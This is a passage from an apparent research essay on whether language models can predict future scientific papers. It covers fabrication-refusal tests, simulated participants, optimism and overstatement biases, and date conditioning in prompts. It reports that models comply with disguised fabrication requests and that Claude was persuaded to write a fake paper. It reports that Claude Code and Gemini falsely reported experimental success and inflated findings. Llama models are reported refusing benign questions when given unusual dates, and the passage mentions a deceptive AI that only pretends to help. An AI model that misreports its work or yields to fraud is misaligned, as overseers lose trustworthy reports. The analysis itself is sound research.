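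The one-in-90 result comes from a small test, so the true rate could be as high as about 6%. It also isn't the rate at which the model gives in to fraudsters, because some of the simulated users had no bad intentions. Another Claude model, Opus 4.5, did the judging, but this is probably a minor problem. Anthropic checked separately whether Opus 4.5 favours work it believes to be Claude's, and found a difference of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

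A determined person can get more out of a model than a simulated user can. *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, describes asking the same model for an absurd but convincing-looking paper. Claude refused a few times, then agreed after some persuasion.

The wording of a request affects how often models refuse to help with misconduct. Meguimtsop and colleagues gave 16 models 270 scenarios involving misconduct, each in four versions from blatant to well disguised. One scenario involves an unfinished training run. In the blatant version, the researcher asks whether it is all right to calculate the missing figures and put them in the table. In the most disguised version, the researcher asks the model to work out the table's final row for round 100 and write a caption. On average, the models refused 79.4% of the most blatant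 requests and 28.3% of the most disguised ones. Fabrication was among the kinds of misconduct they refused less often.

These averages include models from 2024, and newer models usually refused more often than older ones from the same company. The most recent model in the test dates from March 2026, so the best current assistants may do better. GPT-5.5 graded the replies, and its grades matched the majority of three human judges on 91% of a sample of about 1,000.

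None of these tests covers someone who wants to know what future research might find and doesn't intend to submit anything. That person asks for the same text as a fraudster, but openly and for a harmless reason. The models complied with most of the disguised requests, so they would probably comply with this one too. A careful assistant might label the result as fictional, as Grok-4 did with its invented benchmark paper. The label would stop readers from mistaking the paper for a real study, but a user hoping to learn something from the numbers would still have only one sample of what the model predicts such papers would report.

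## Whether models expect too many positive results

The fourth premise, that a predictor applies what it has learned about journals when it writes findings it doesn't know, has a consequence that researchers can check without naming a journal. Most published science favours positive results, so a model that carries this preference over should expect too many experiments to work, whatever the prompt. (A positive result needn't be good news. A trial that shows a drug causing strokes is positive.)

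The abstracts that ChatGPT invented fit this pattern, since all five of the public ones reported a significant result, but there is no baseline for how many should have. Later studies compared models' expectations with real outcomes.

If models do expect too many positive results, the cause could be the shortage of null results in the published record, as the premise requires. But it could also be a statistical artifact that arises because simulated answers vary too little, or a tendency that models acquire in post-training.

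### Simulated participants

Researchers can use a language model in place of the people in an experiment. They describe a person and a situation, the model answers as that person might, and once they have enough answers they run the usual statistics. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, did this for 156 psychology and management experiments from top social science journals, using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73–81% of the main effects and 46–63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The simulated effects were about two to three times larger than those in people.

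When the original study had found no significant effect, the simulations still produced a significant result 68–83% of the time. If the original null results were correct and the simulated answers behaved like human ones, the rate would be about 5%. An earlier version of the study, *Can AI replace human subjects?*, used only GPT-4 and found a similar rate of 71.6%. In that version, only 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect.

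Cui and colleagues suggest that simulated participants may give cleaner data, letting the simulations detect small effects the original studies missed. Even if the simulations detected every real effect, a rate of 68% would require about two thirds of the original null results to be missed effects. That is possible, because few effects in psychology are exactly zero, but Cui and colleagues also accept that the models may produce exaggerated effects.

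A model can agree with the original paper and still be wrong. In SCORE, the large replication programme, only 49% of papers replicated. If the experiments here are at all similar, a model that reproduces three quarters of them is reproducing some findings that wouldn't recur in people.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tested this with 14 studies that other researchers had already repeated, nine successfully and five not. They checked whether simulated participants supported the findings that had replicated and not the others. The best of four models scored 77% on F1, which rewards finding the target cases and avoiding false alarms. If the targets were the studies that replicated, predicting success for all 14 would have scored 78%. This is little evidence that simulations can separate sound findings from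 unsound ones, though 14 studies is a very small sample.

Some of the agreement may also come from memorization, since the models' training data probably described many of these experiments. But memorization can't easily explain the models' results on experiments that originally found no effect, because a model that had memorized a null result should have reproduced it.

### Answers that vary too little

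When a language model plays different people, its answers to the same question may vary less than real people's do, a problem that Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) described for GPT-3.5 in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. Low variation could produce both the large effects and the significant nulls, even if the model had no expectations about how experiments turn out.

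To compare two groups of n people each, a researcher calculates

t = difference between the group averages / (standard deviation × √(2/n))

and calls the result significant if t is larger than about 2. Suppose 100 people in each group rate a job applicant from 1 to 7, and the group averages differ by 0.2 points. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, t is 0.94 and the study has found nothing. If simulated people give the same averages but their standard deviation is only 0.5, t is 2.8 and the result is clearly significant. Researchers often report an effect as the difference divided by the standard deviation, and by that measure it has tripled, from 0.13 to 0.40.

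The simulations by Cui and colleagues had narrower confidence intervals than the human studies, as this explanation predicts. The explanation may well account for most of what they found.

The inflation also varies widely between models. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) had three models imitate 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of them with a label giving an AI system's verdict. The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in the human ratings. The figure was 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 0.1% for Google's Gemma 2 9B, but 16.8% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model. This was only one experiment, but it shows that a model can get the size of an effect roughly right.

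Published effects are a poor standard for judging exaggeration, because selection has probably inflated them already. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, had a better standard, because their 70 US survey experiments were all preregistered. Researchers who record their plans beforehand have less room for selective reporting. GPT-4 simulated the participants. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper from the same project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the simulated and real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

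GPT-4 could therefore tell strong treatments from weak ones, which it couldn't have done by predicting that every treatment would work. But it overestimated the effects, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, a review of such simulations. A model that had learned inflated effect sizes from journals would make this error, but so might a model whose answers varied too little.

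These prompts only asked the model to rate a headline or react to a story, not to say how the experiment came out, so any influence of the selection filter on its answers would be indirect.

### Forecasting the result

Asking a model to predict the result directly avoids the problem of low variation. *Automated Social Science* (2024) describes a system that designs social science experiments and runs them on simulated people. When the researchers described four of these experiments to a language model and asked how strongly each factor would affect the outcome, its estimates were on average 13.2 times too large, though the comparison was with simulated results rather than data from real people. The model also predicted individual outcomes far better once the researchers gave it a statistical model fitted to other results, so it may mainly have lacked information about the scale of the effects.

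Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested much newer models on real experiments. They used eight tasks from past data science competitions, such as predicting taxi fares and recognising dog breeds. Three models proposed changes to a working program. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the score and for the other half to be plausible but make it worse. They ran every change, and then five models forecast the new score for each of the 269 usable changes, given the code, the old score and a description of the change.

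| Model | R² | Right direction | Slope | Actual change per unit forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

R² measures how closely the forecasts follow the outcomes, where 1 is a perfect match. Even the best model's R² was only about 0.5, and all five models were better at predicting whether a change would help than how much. Some of the mistakes were large. For example, when GPT-6 Astra was asked for a change that would harm the dog-breed program, it suggested a much stronger penalty on complicated solutions. Opus 5.5 forecast a big drop in performance, but performance rose by almost as much.

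The models showed no general tendency to predict success. On average, they forecast almost no effect for changes that had none, and their forecasts were no more favorable for their own ideas than for other models' ideas.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. They base this on how much the forecast rises for each unit of actual change (the slope), where a unit is the typical spread of outcomes on a task. When a change improved the score by two units, Opus 5.5 had typically forecast an improvement of about 1.2.

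But every forecaster with incomplete information fails to foresee some of the large changes. If a forecaster always gave the best estimate that its information allowed, its slope would equal its R², and all five slopes in the table are higher than the corresponding R². The last column divides R² by the slope to show how much of the predicted change occurred on average, which was about 80% for Opus 5.5 and about 62% for Kimi K3. The forecasts were therefore too large and, like published estimates, needed shrinking. They exaggerated harmful changes as well as helpful ones, so this wasn't a bias towards good news.

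The test may have made this bias easy to avoid. The prompt included a warning that changes sometimes make things worse and a request for honest predictions, "negative outcomes included". Many of the ideas were designed to fail, often for reasons a model could identify. A prompt for a paper in a top journal includes neither this kind of warning nor a request for a forecast.

### Probabilities that add up to more than 100

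Post-training could make a model too hopeful even if its training text didn't. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for this in 16 models by asking about 60 situations in two ways. One prompt might ask for the chance that a student passes an exam, and another for the chance that the student doesn't. The two answers should add up to 100. The benchmark's score is

P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

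with both probabilities in per cent, and a positive score counts as optimism. Fourteen of the models scored between +4.2 and +16.6. Two of Anthropic's models came out as pessimistic, Claude Opus 4.6 with −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with −7.7.

"Optimism" is a misleading name for this score, because a positive value means that a model tends to overrate whichever outcome the question names. The score equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change it. A model that gave every start-up a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure would score zero, however many went bankrupt. GPT-5.4-mini scored +13.1 because it gave good outcomes an average of 57% and bad outcomes an average of 56%. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that both probabilities are inflated in this case.

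Overrating named outcomes may be the more important fault for scientific papers. A hypothesis is a named outcome, so a model with this fault would confirm too many hypotheses, whether or not the results were good news. This is an inference, though, because the questions were about ordinary life, business, policy and health, and had no correct answers to check the models' answers against.

The benchmark is more informative about where such a tendency comes from, because Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models with the assistants built from them. Six of the base models scored above zero and five below. Post-training lowered the score in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Post-training reversed the sign of the score in six of the 11 pairs.

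Base models reflect their training text most directly. If the text alone determined the bias, base models should lean the same way, and later training shouldn't push two families in opposite directions. Cho and Koshiyama attribute the direction of the bias to post-training, which is reasonable for these two families, but they don't know which part of post-training is responsible.

The direction also depends on the task. In a small pilot with seven models, ratings of the opportunities and risks in a situation summed to more than they should, while recommendations for and against acting summed to less than they should in six of the seven. A model's score on probability questions may therefore be a poor predictor of how it writes a results section.

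### A record with few failures

Two papers from 2026 argue that models inherit a bias from the published record itself, but neither measures it in a model.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, defines a "null result gap":

gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true

For psychology, Chauhan takes these shares to be 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. That gap is probably too high, because it counts every failed replication as a false claim. The rough estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 60 and 35 points. The choosy journal in the earlier arithmetic printed only positive results, and 76% of them were correct, so its gap was 24 points.

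Chauhan then considers AI systems that carry out research by themselves. Such a system searches for papers, writes up what it finds and uses a model to judge the result, and Chauhan argues that each step favours positive claims. The paper gives the steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which combine to about 2.18. These numbers are assumptions, loosely based on studies of related biases, and Chauhan states that they don't measure any system in use. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22. A difference between two shares can't exceed 1, so Chauhan treats the result as an index. Because the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, the calculation can't represent a step that reduces the bias, such as a reviewer model that catches weak evidence.

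Chauhan's example of how this could happen is more persuasive than the arithmetic. Ego depletion is the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it afterwards. Many early studies supported it, but a large replication by many laboratories found little sign of it. An AI system that retrieved only the early studies could propose it as a promising basis for new treatments. It is unclear whether current systems would make this mistake, since the failed replication is well known and a model's training data may also cover it.

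*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes a direct test but reports no data. Researchers would take 200–500 completed clinical trials, show models what was known when each trial began, and ask how likely it was to succeed. The paper predicts that models will be too confident of success in the trials that failed. Unlike the experiment that varies the journal in the prompt, this one would ask models for a forecast instead of a paper.

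The proposal needs a measure that detects overestimation. Its main measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a model ranks a successful trial above a failed one. This depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model that overestimated every trial's chances by 20 points could get a perfect score. Comparing the average forecast with the share of trials that succeeded would reveal the bias.

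The paper also suggests that researchers measure publication bias in several areas of medicine and check whether models overestimate success most where the bias is worst. This could help to separate the explanations, because there is no obvious reason why post-training would produce that pattern.

Some evidence suggests that a lack of failures in training data matters. The same paper cites Toniato and colleagues, who found that a language model predicted chemical reactions better when its training included failed ones. But machine learning also has few published failures. In a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations for fluids, also cited there, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, and most of those claims relied on weak comparisons. The models that Bansal and colleagues tested were presumably trained on papers like these, yet they forecast failures about as readily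 as successes.

Low variation best explains why simulations produced significant results where the original studies had null results, and post-training best explains the opposite shifts in Qwen and Llama. The missing null results could contribute to the inflated effect sizes, but no experiment has yet isolated their influence.

### Overstated writing

A model can forecast results sensibly and still exaggerate them when writing them up. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to have AI models take a machine learning project from an idea to a finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the planning and evaluation, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code wrote the code and the papers. Three attempts failed. The models repeatedly reported success when the experiments had plainly gone wrong, partly because they relied on their own summaries instead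 of the raw results. In one case they kept testing a hypothesis even though the method they were comparing against performed 95% below its known level.

When writing up, Claude Code described work as "the first ever paper" in its area or claimed "seminal contributions", regardless of the results. The experiments had produced real data, so it was overstating findings rather than fabricating them. Trehan and Chopra had to tone down the drafts. They suspect post-training, which rewards models for being agreeable and helpful, but they also note that models have few records of failed research to learn from, which could be another cause. They watched only four projects and didn't count how often each problem occurred.

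The fourth project produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. Its main result was that a plausible way of detecting attempts to get round a chatbot's safety rules doesn't work well. So models don't always turn a null result into a positive one, at least when people are checking.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured overstatement on a much larger scale. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which came from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*. A summary counted as too broad if it dropped limits in the original, for example by turning a finding about the patients in a trial into a claim about patients in general, changing "reduced" to "reduces", or adding a recommendation.

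One original abstract reported that dulaglutide, taken weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. This overstated what the trial had shown, though the trial itself may have been sound.

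Summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B had broad conclusions more often than the medical abstracts they were based on, by 26–73 percentage points depending on the model and prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with experts who had summarised 100 medical articles for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts', which didn't differ significantly from the articles.

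The training text could explain part of this. Of the original abstracts, 88 of the 100 from general science journals contained a broad conclusion, compared with 20 of the 100 from medical journals. A model that had learned how scientists usually write might broaden the conclusion of a cautious medical abstract just because such caution is unusual.

But the models differed too much for the training text to be the whole explanation, since their developers probably trained them on much the same literature. With a plain request for a summary, the share of medical abstracts with a broad conclusion rose by 69 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and by only 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during post-training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, though they didn't test this. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave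 differently.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse. DeepSeek's increase grew from 26 points to 67, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4.

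## Asking for a breakthrough or for a paper from a future year

A prompt that asks for a breakthrough, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, already specifies a very striking claim. Whether the model would have exaggerated by itself therefore matters less than how a document making such a claim would most likely have come about.

### Two requests for a solution

Hubinger and colleagues tried this on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback. They gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The continuation began "Unfortunately, there is no single solution", then described steps that a solution might involve, such as defining the AI system's goals. They concluded that, according to GPT-3.5's predictions, a paper with this title wouldn't contain a solution. They thought this was probably correct, at least for a paper written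 at the time.

They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the same title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the thought experiment about the camera and the diamond. This time the generated text contained a claim that the report "presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem" and a promise of a set of principles and strategies, but the printed passage ends before any of them appear.

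A source label therefore changed what the paper claimed, and unlike in the other comparisons, the researchers varied nothing else in the title. But they compared only one pair of outputs, each from a first attempt. The extra training could also explain the second output, since it rewards a model for giving users what they ask for. When the team tried some of these prompts on the base model, the output was often repetitive, though the base model also didn't seem to treat the plain title as a real solution.

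Hubinger and colleagues point out that the second prompt had only produced a prediction of an article that *claims* to solve the problem, which may not be the model's best attempt at solving it. If a model had learned a useful but partial idea, its best attempt would explain the idea and admit the gaps rather than announce a full solution. The people who write articles announcing full solutions also may not be the ones with the best ideas.

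*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a 2022 forum post, makes the same point more generally. Conditioning a predictor selects for likely outcomes rather than good ones. Someone who asks for a world with a lot of paperclips gets one where a person buys them from a shop, because that is the most ordinary way to satisfy the request.

The post also borrows an example from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel with time travel. A person arranges to receive a note from their future self containing a password, and resolves to alter the note before sending it back if the password is wrong. This is meant to leave only one consistent history, in which the password is right, but a note that reads "Do not mess with time" is also consistent and takes less to bring about. Similarly, an article that only announces a solution satisfies the prompt more easily than one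 that contains a solution.

### Why someone would add a date

Some invented numbers show how bad the odds are without a date. Say that this year brings an expected 0.01 papers that really solve the alignment problem (roughly a one in a hundred chance of a single such paper) and 20 that claim to solve it but don't. The chance that a claimed solution is genuine is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 20) ≈ 0.05%

A perfect predictor, asked for a paper that claims a solution, would write a false one about 1,999 times out of 2,000.

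By 2050 the field may know much more. If that year brings 5 genuine papers and still 20 false ones, 20% of claimed solutions will be genuine. Adding "2050" to the prompt then improves the odds 400-fold because a larger share of such claims are true in that year, even though the model has learned nothing new about alignment.

This only works if the model treats the date as authentic. Suppose it assigns a 10% chance to the document really being from 2050 and a 90% chance to its being fiction written today. The chance of a genuine solution is 10% of 20%, or 2%. The model writes fiction in 90% of cases and a sincere but wrong paper from 2050 in the remaining 8%.

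At 2%, adding the date is still 40 times better than leaving it out. The advantage disappears when the chance of authenticity falls to about one in 400, because 0.25% of 20% is 0.05%, the same as without the date. Below that, the prompt would do better without the date.

A famous unsolved problem may attract more false solutions as the field grows. With 200 false papers in 2050 instead of 20, the share of genuine ones falls from 20% to 2.4%. Multiplying that by the 10% chance of authenticity gives 0.24%.

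Even the 2% is a ceiling, because the predictor would still have to work out what the genuine solution was.

Hubinger and colleagues worried about asking for a breakthrough dated to the present for two reasons. If nobody alive could plausibly produce the work, a good predictor won't produce it either, even if it is able to. And if the prompt states that somebody did produce it, the predictor may infer that something very strange has happened. A date far enough ahead eases both problems by making the breakthrough less surprising. But they also thought that the future could contain dangerous AI systems whose writings nobody should want to predict, and they did not say whether asking for the present or the future was better.

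### Whether models treat future dates as authentic

A predictor has good reason to give the date "2050" almost no chance of being authentic, because every document in its training data with that date is a story, a forecast, a joke or a mistake. But the training data covers many years, so a later version of the data could plausibly include later ones. Developers also sometimes train a finished model on newer text. Hubinger and colleagues add that a model must be at least somewhat uncertain about when its data collection stopped.

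Models seem unreliable at reporting their own training cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated from xAI's Grok-4's answers about dated events that its training data ran until at least late 2024. When asked directly, Grok-4 gave November 2023. An error of a year or so might help a date slightly past the cutoff seem authentic, but it makes little difference for a date decades away.

Hubinger and colleagues looked for evidence that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They showed newspaper excerpts to text-davinci-002, an earlier version of the model, and asked whether the excerpts were authentic. The model often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing else in the text indicated when it was written. But the pattern was erratic, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted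 an article about the Democrats' success in midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when no midterms take place, and one about snow in New York dated July. Missing these clues makes the model an unreliable judge of authenticity, and the team held their view only weakly.

These tests also led them to remove one of their own examples. An earlier version of the paper had a prompt with a future date, which they replaced with "ARC Technical Report" because they were no longer convinced that the date had a real effect.

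Changing the date in a prompt affects a model's output even when the date is irrelevant. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, gave six models ordinary test questions and varied only the date in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a user's message. They had the software always choose the most likely token, as Hubinger and colleagues did, so that chance couldn't explain any difference. Switching from one date to another within 2024–2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Overall scores hardly moved, because the changes mostly cancelled out. The wording changed much more often, in 38–81% of answers depending on the model. Anyone who adds "2050" to a prompt and gets a more impressive paper should therefore also try "2025" and "2026" before concluding that the paper improved because the date was in the future.

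Zahran and colleagues also searched for the most disruptive dates in any year from 0 to 9999. A date in the year 3846 lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B on a general knowledge test by 36.5 percentage points. Most of the losses in the two Llama models occurred because the unusual dates made them refuse to answer, even though the questions had nothing to do with time. The other four models showed no significant loss. Some past dates also caused large losses, including one in 1342 that lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B on a mathematics test by 28.1 points. These models were therefore reacting to unusual dates in general, not only future ones.

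The most informative test uses verb tense. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested how models continue sentences that begin "In 2010 there" or "In 2040 there". Continuing with "was" or "were" implies that the year has passed, while "is", "are" or "will" implies that it is present or still to come. The implied current year is the first for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past forms. In 13 base models, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

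The researchers then gave a small model, OLMo2-1B, every year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. One version had extra training with a date in its system prompt. When asked for the current year, this version gave the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When told the year was 2058, it answered 2058 but wrote as though it were 2030. It wrote as though it were 2023 when told the year was 2223.

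Larger and newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families did somewhat better. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, always gave the stated year when asked, and its tenses matched that year in 53.3% of cases, while every other model was below 40%.

A paper that a model writes under the date 2050 may therefore still rest on the assumptions of the 2020s. Hubinger and colleagues had noticed something similar in GPT-3.5, which tended to use "today" for the real present even when they told it to write from the future. The grammar test is narrow, though, because a model could get its tenses wrong and still make a reasonable guess about the medicine of 2050, or get them right and guess poorly.

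Google's Gemini 3 had trouble even with genuine documents from after its training data. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes an early test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model's data went up to 2024, and without internet access it did not accept that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. Storyboard18 dates the test to the day before the model's release in November 2025.

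Even with internet access, a model can doubt the current date. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote before answering questions in February 2026. After finding real news reports from that year, it wrote that they suggested "alternate reality or satire". Elsewhere its reasoning raised the possibility of a test, a wrongly set clock, or a user who wanted a forecast presented as news. If a model doubts real reports from only a year or two after its training data, it is unlikely to treat a paper as coming from 2050 just because the prompt gives that date. However, these are one user's selected examples, and they may reflect Gemini's post-training more than its predictions about text.

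Gemini nearly always gave a reasonable answer in the end, which complicates the earlier calculation. An assistant can treat a date as fictional and still write from that date because the user seems to want it. Its output then depends on how it interprets the request. Someone who asks for a paper from 2050 can't have a real one in mind, so writing good fiction is a sensible way to respond.

### Training a model to predict later text

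Hubinger and colleagues thought that developers could probably train models to make real predictions about the future, and they proposed two ways to do it. One is to present the training data in chronological order. The model would then always be predicting text newer than any it had seen, so a question about next year would resemble the task it was trained on.

They acknowledged a difficulty with this. A model trained on data with no large gaps only practises predicting a tiny step ahead, and when the data does have large gaps, there are few to learn from. A model that predicts the next minute well might go further by taking many small steps, but it may not be able to jump straight to 2050.

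Models trained only on text up to a certain date can struggle to predict what comes next. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tested whether such models could name the winner of the next US presidential election. They got none of five right, and three times they named the sitting president. The constitution barred two of those presidents, Bill Clinton in 2000 and George W. Bush in 2008, from a third term. The test was mainly a check that no later text had slipped into the training data, so the wrong answers were a good sign. But they also suggest that a model without knowledge of the future may simply predict more of the present. That is at least a sensible guess for an election, but it doesn't work for a breakthrough, which by definition departs from what came before.

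In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model with a much older cutoff. It has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and learned only from English text published before 1931. They measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, taken from a *New York Times* feature, were under the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were harder for it to predict, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, after which the difficulty levelled off. The descriptions of earlier events came from the same modern feature, so modern prose alone can't explain the increase in difficulty. A paper from the 2050s might be similarly hard for a current model to predict, even if the model fully treated the date as real.

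Levine and colleagues also suggest testing whether such a model can arrive at discoveries made after its cutoff. Their examples include Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. A researcher could test prompting for future breakthroughs almost directly by giving the model a title, a journal and the date 1936, then comparing its output with Turing's paper.

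The main problem with that experiment would be later text leaking into the training data. The 1930 model had learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations from documents with wrong dates or later editorial notes. If a few pages on computing had also slipped in, the model could appear to discover something that was already in its training data.

Telling an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1930 is probably no substitute for using a model that really lacks later knowledge, though it would be simpler. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested a milder version with nine models and 470 forecasting questions, instructing the models to use only knowledge from before a certain date. They still didn't behave like models that lacked the later knowledge.

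The other remedy Hubinger and colleagues proposed is to label every training document with its true date and web address. A user could then set the label to 2050 and a reliable journal's address, instead of putting a date in the text, where anyone could have written it. They suggested inserting the labels at random points in documents, so that a user could paste in any passage, start a label after it and see which dates the model assigns high probability. This would replace the invented 10% in the calculation with a measurement.

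They also wanted developers to commit publicly to never training on false labels. Otherwise a model might learn that a label with an odd date is probably a mistake. Users could still supply false labels after training, since the model would ideally have learned only how labels work in training data.

Most developers do not seem to do this yet. Duderstadt and Helm (2026), in *A Model of the Language Process*, write that most large language models learn from text without explicit dates. Their model, TLM-1, learns to predict a document's contents and publication date together. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) cites Dhingra and colleagues, who trained models on dated text and found that the models could link facts to particular times. *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping labels that show where news text came from, and lists publication date among the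 labels its method could test next.

All of these labels refer to dates in the past. A model can learn from examples what "2015" on a document implies, but its training data contains no genuine document labelled "2050". It would have to infer what another 25 years might bring from the differences between 2005, 2015 and 2025.

Training on documents in date order may not work well with labelling them by year. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) derives how much a year label helps a model predict its training text, and finds that it helps much less when the text is in date order than when it is shuffled. If all the documents in the current stretch of training come from 2010, a label that reads "2010" adds almost no information. Training in date order would therefore do less to teach the model to use the label, and a user who types "2050" is relying on the model to use it.

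Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on top of a finished model, has also had some success. van Adrichem and colleagues added a fixed number to the years in OLMo2-1B's fine-tuning data. When the target year was 2041, the model's tenses implied that it was 2040. A target of 2058 gave 2050, but with a target of 2223 the implied year fell back to 2022. The shifted dates changed the year the model seemed to be writing in, but the data contained no information about the 2040s. *Time-R1* (2025) trained a model to forecast by having it predict when news events after its cutoff would happen. Its predictions only ran to February 2025, months past its latest real news, so the method is still far from predicting the science of 2050.

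### Other explanations for a breakthrough

The calculation sorted papers into genuine solutions, false solutions and fiction. False solutions and fiction can come about in several different ways, and changing the date affects each way differently.

The most familiar possibility is an honest error. The earlier calculation for surprising hypotheses fully applies, because few claims have a lower prior probability than a cure for a disease no one has yet been able to cure.

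An overconfident author is harder to rule out. Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* imagines a prompt that introduces Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher", followed by an interview in which she does well on a set of research tasks. The model might be portraying "Aligned Alice", who is as good as she says. But it might also be portraying "Confused Alice", who sincerely believes it and happened to do well. (There is a third possibility, "Deceptive Alice", an AI that only pretends to help.)

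Confused Alice is an example of the winner's curse. Suppose one researcher would certainly pass the tasks, and 1,000 overconfident ones each have a 1% chance of passing by luck. About ten of them will pass, so someone who claims to be the best and has passed is about ten times as likely to be Confused Alice as the capable researcher. She has no doubts, so a model that portrays her well will produce a confident, serious and mistaken paper. Jermyn's remedy is to add evidence of related ability to the prompt, such as proofs of 132 theorems.

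Text that makes a grander claim is more likely to be parody or fiction. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", a title that would suit either a serious prompt or an April Fools' post. They suggest specifying that the post didn't go up on 1 April and was still there on later days. They considered this a fairly minor problem in the long run, because further observations can keep making a joke less likely. That seems reasonable for parody, which usually depends on readers noticing it. Serious fiction is harder to rule out, because a novelist can add as many convincing details as the prompt requires.

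The document might also be a prompt. The internet now contains many examples of people asking language models for breakthroughs, so a model could correctly identify "*Nature*, 2050: a cure for Alzheimer's disease" as another one. A base model might then continue with more instructions instead of a paper. Gemini made a similar inference when it suspected that it was being tested.

Finally, an AI could have written the paper. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which in 1990 was most likely played by outstanding humans but by 2022 almost certainly involved a computer. As AI improves, very good research will also become more likely to have an AI author, especially if it is dated far in the future.

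They had already seen this explanation in a bland article on the future of AI by text-davinci-002, which ended with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." They note that the model's extra training could have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

A paper written by an AI can still be right, and a cure that works is welcome whoever found it. Hubinger and colleagues worried that an AI with its own aims might publish a flawed solution to mislead people. For someone who just wants a good paper, the more ordinary problem is that a model portraying a much better AI still has only its own abilities, so it may copy how that AI would write without matching the quality of its ideas.

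The chess example also differs from a breakthrough prompt because the moves of a strong game show how well it was played, while a title announcing a cure shows only that someone claimed to have one. Conditioning a predictor on good work favours capable authors, human or AI, but conditioning it on a grand claim also favours anyone who would make the claim without being able to support it.

| How the paper came about | What changing the date to 2050 does | Could a reader tell from the text? |
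|---|---|---|
| Genuine breakthrough | Makes it much more likely | Only by checking the work |
| Honest error | Changes little | Only by checking the work |
| Overconfident author | Changes little | Only by checking the work |
| Parody | Makes it more likely if the model doubts the date | Usually |
| Fiction | Makes it more likely if the model doubts the date | Sometimes |
| Prompt or test | Makes it more likely | Often, if the text turns into instructions |
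| AI author | Makes it more likely | Not reliably |

### Announced and surviving breakthroughs

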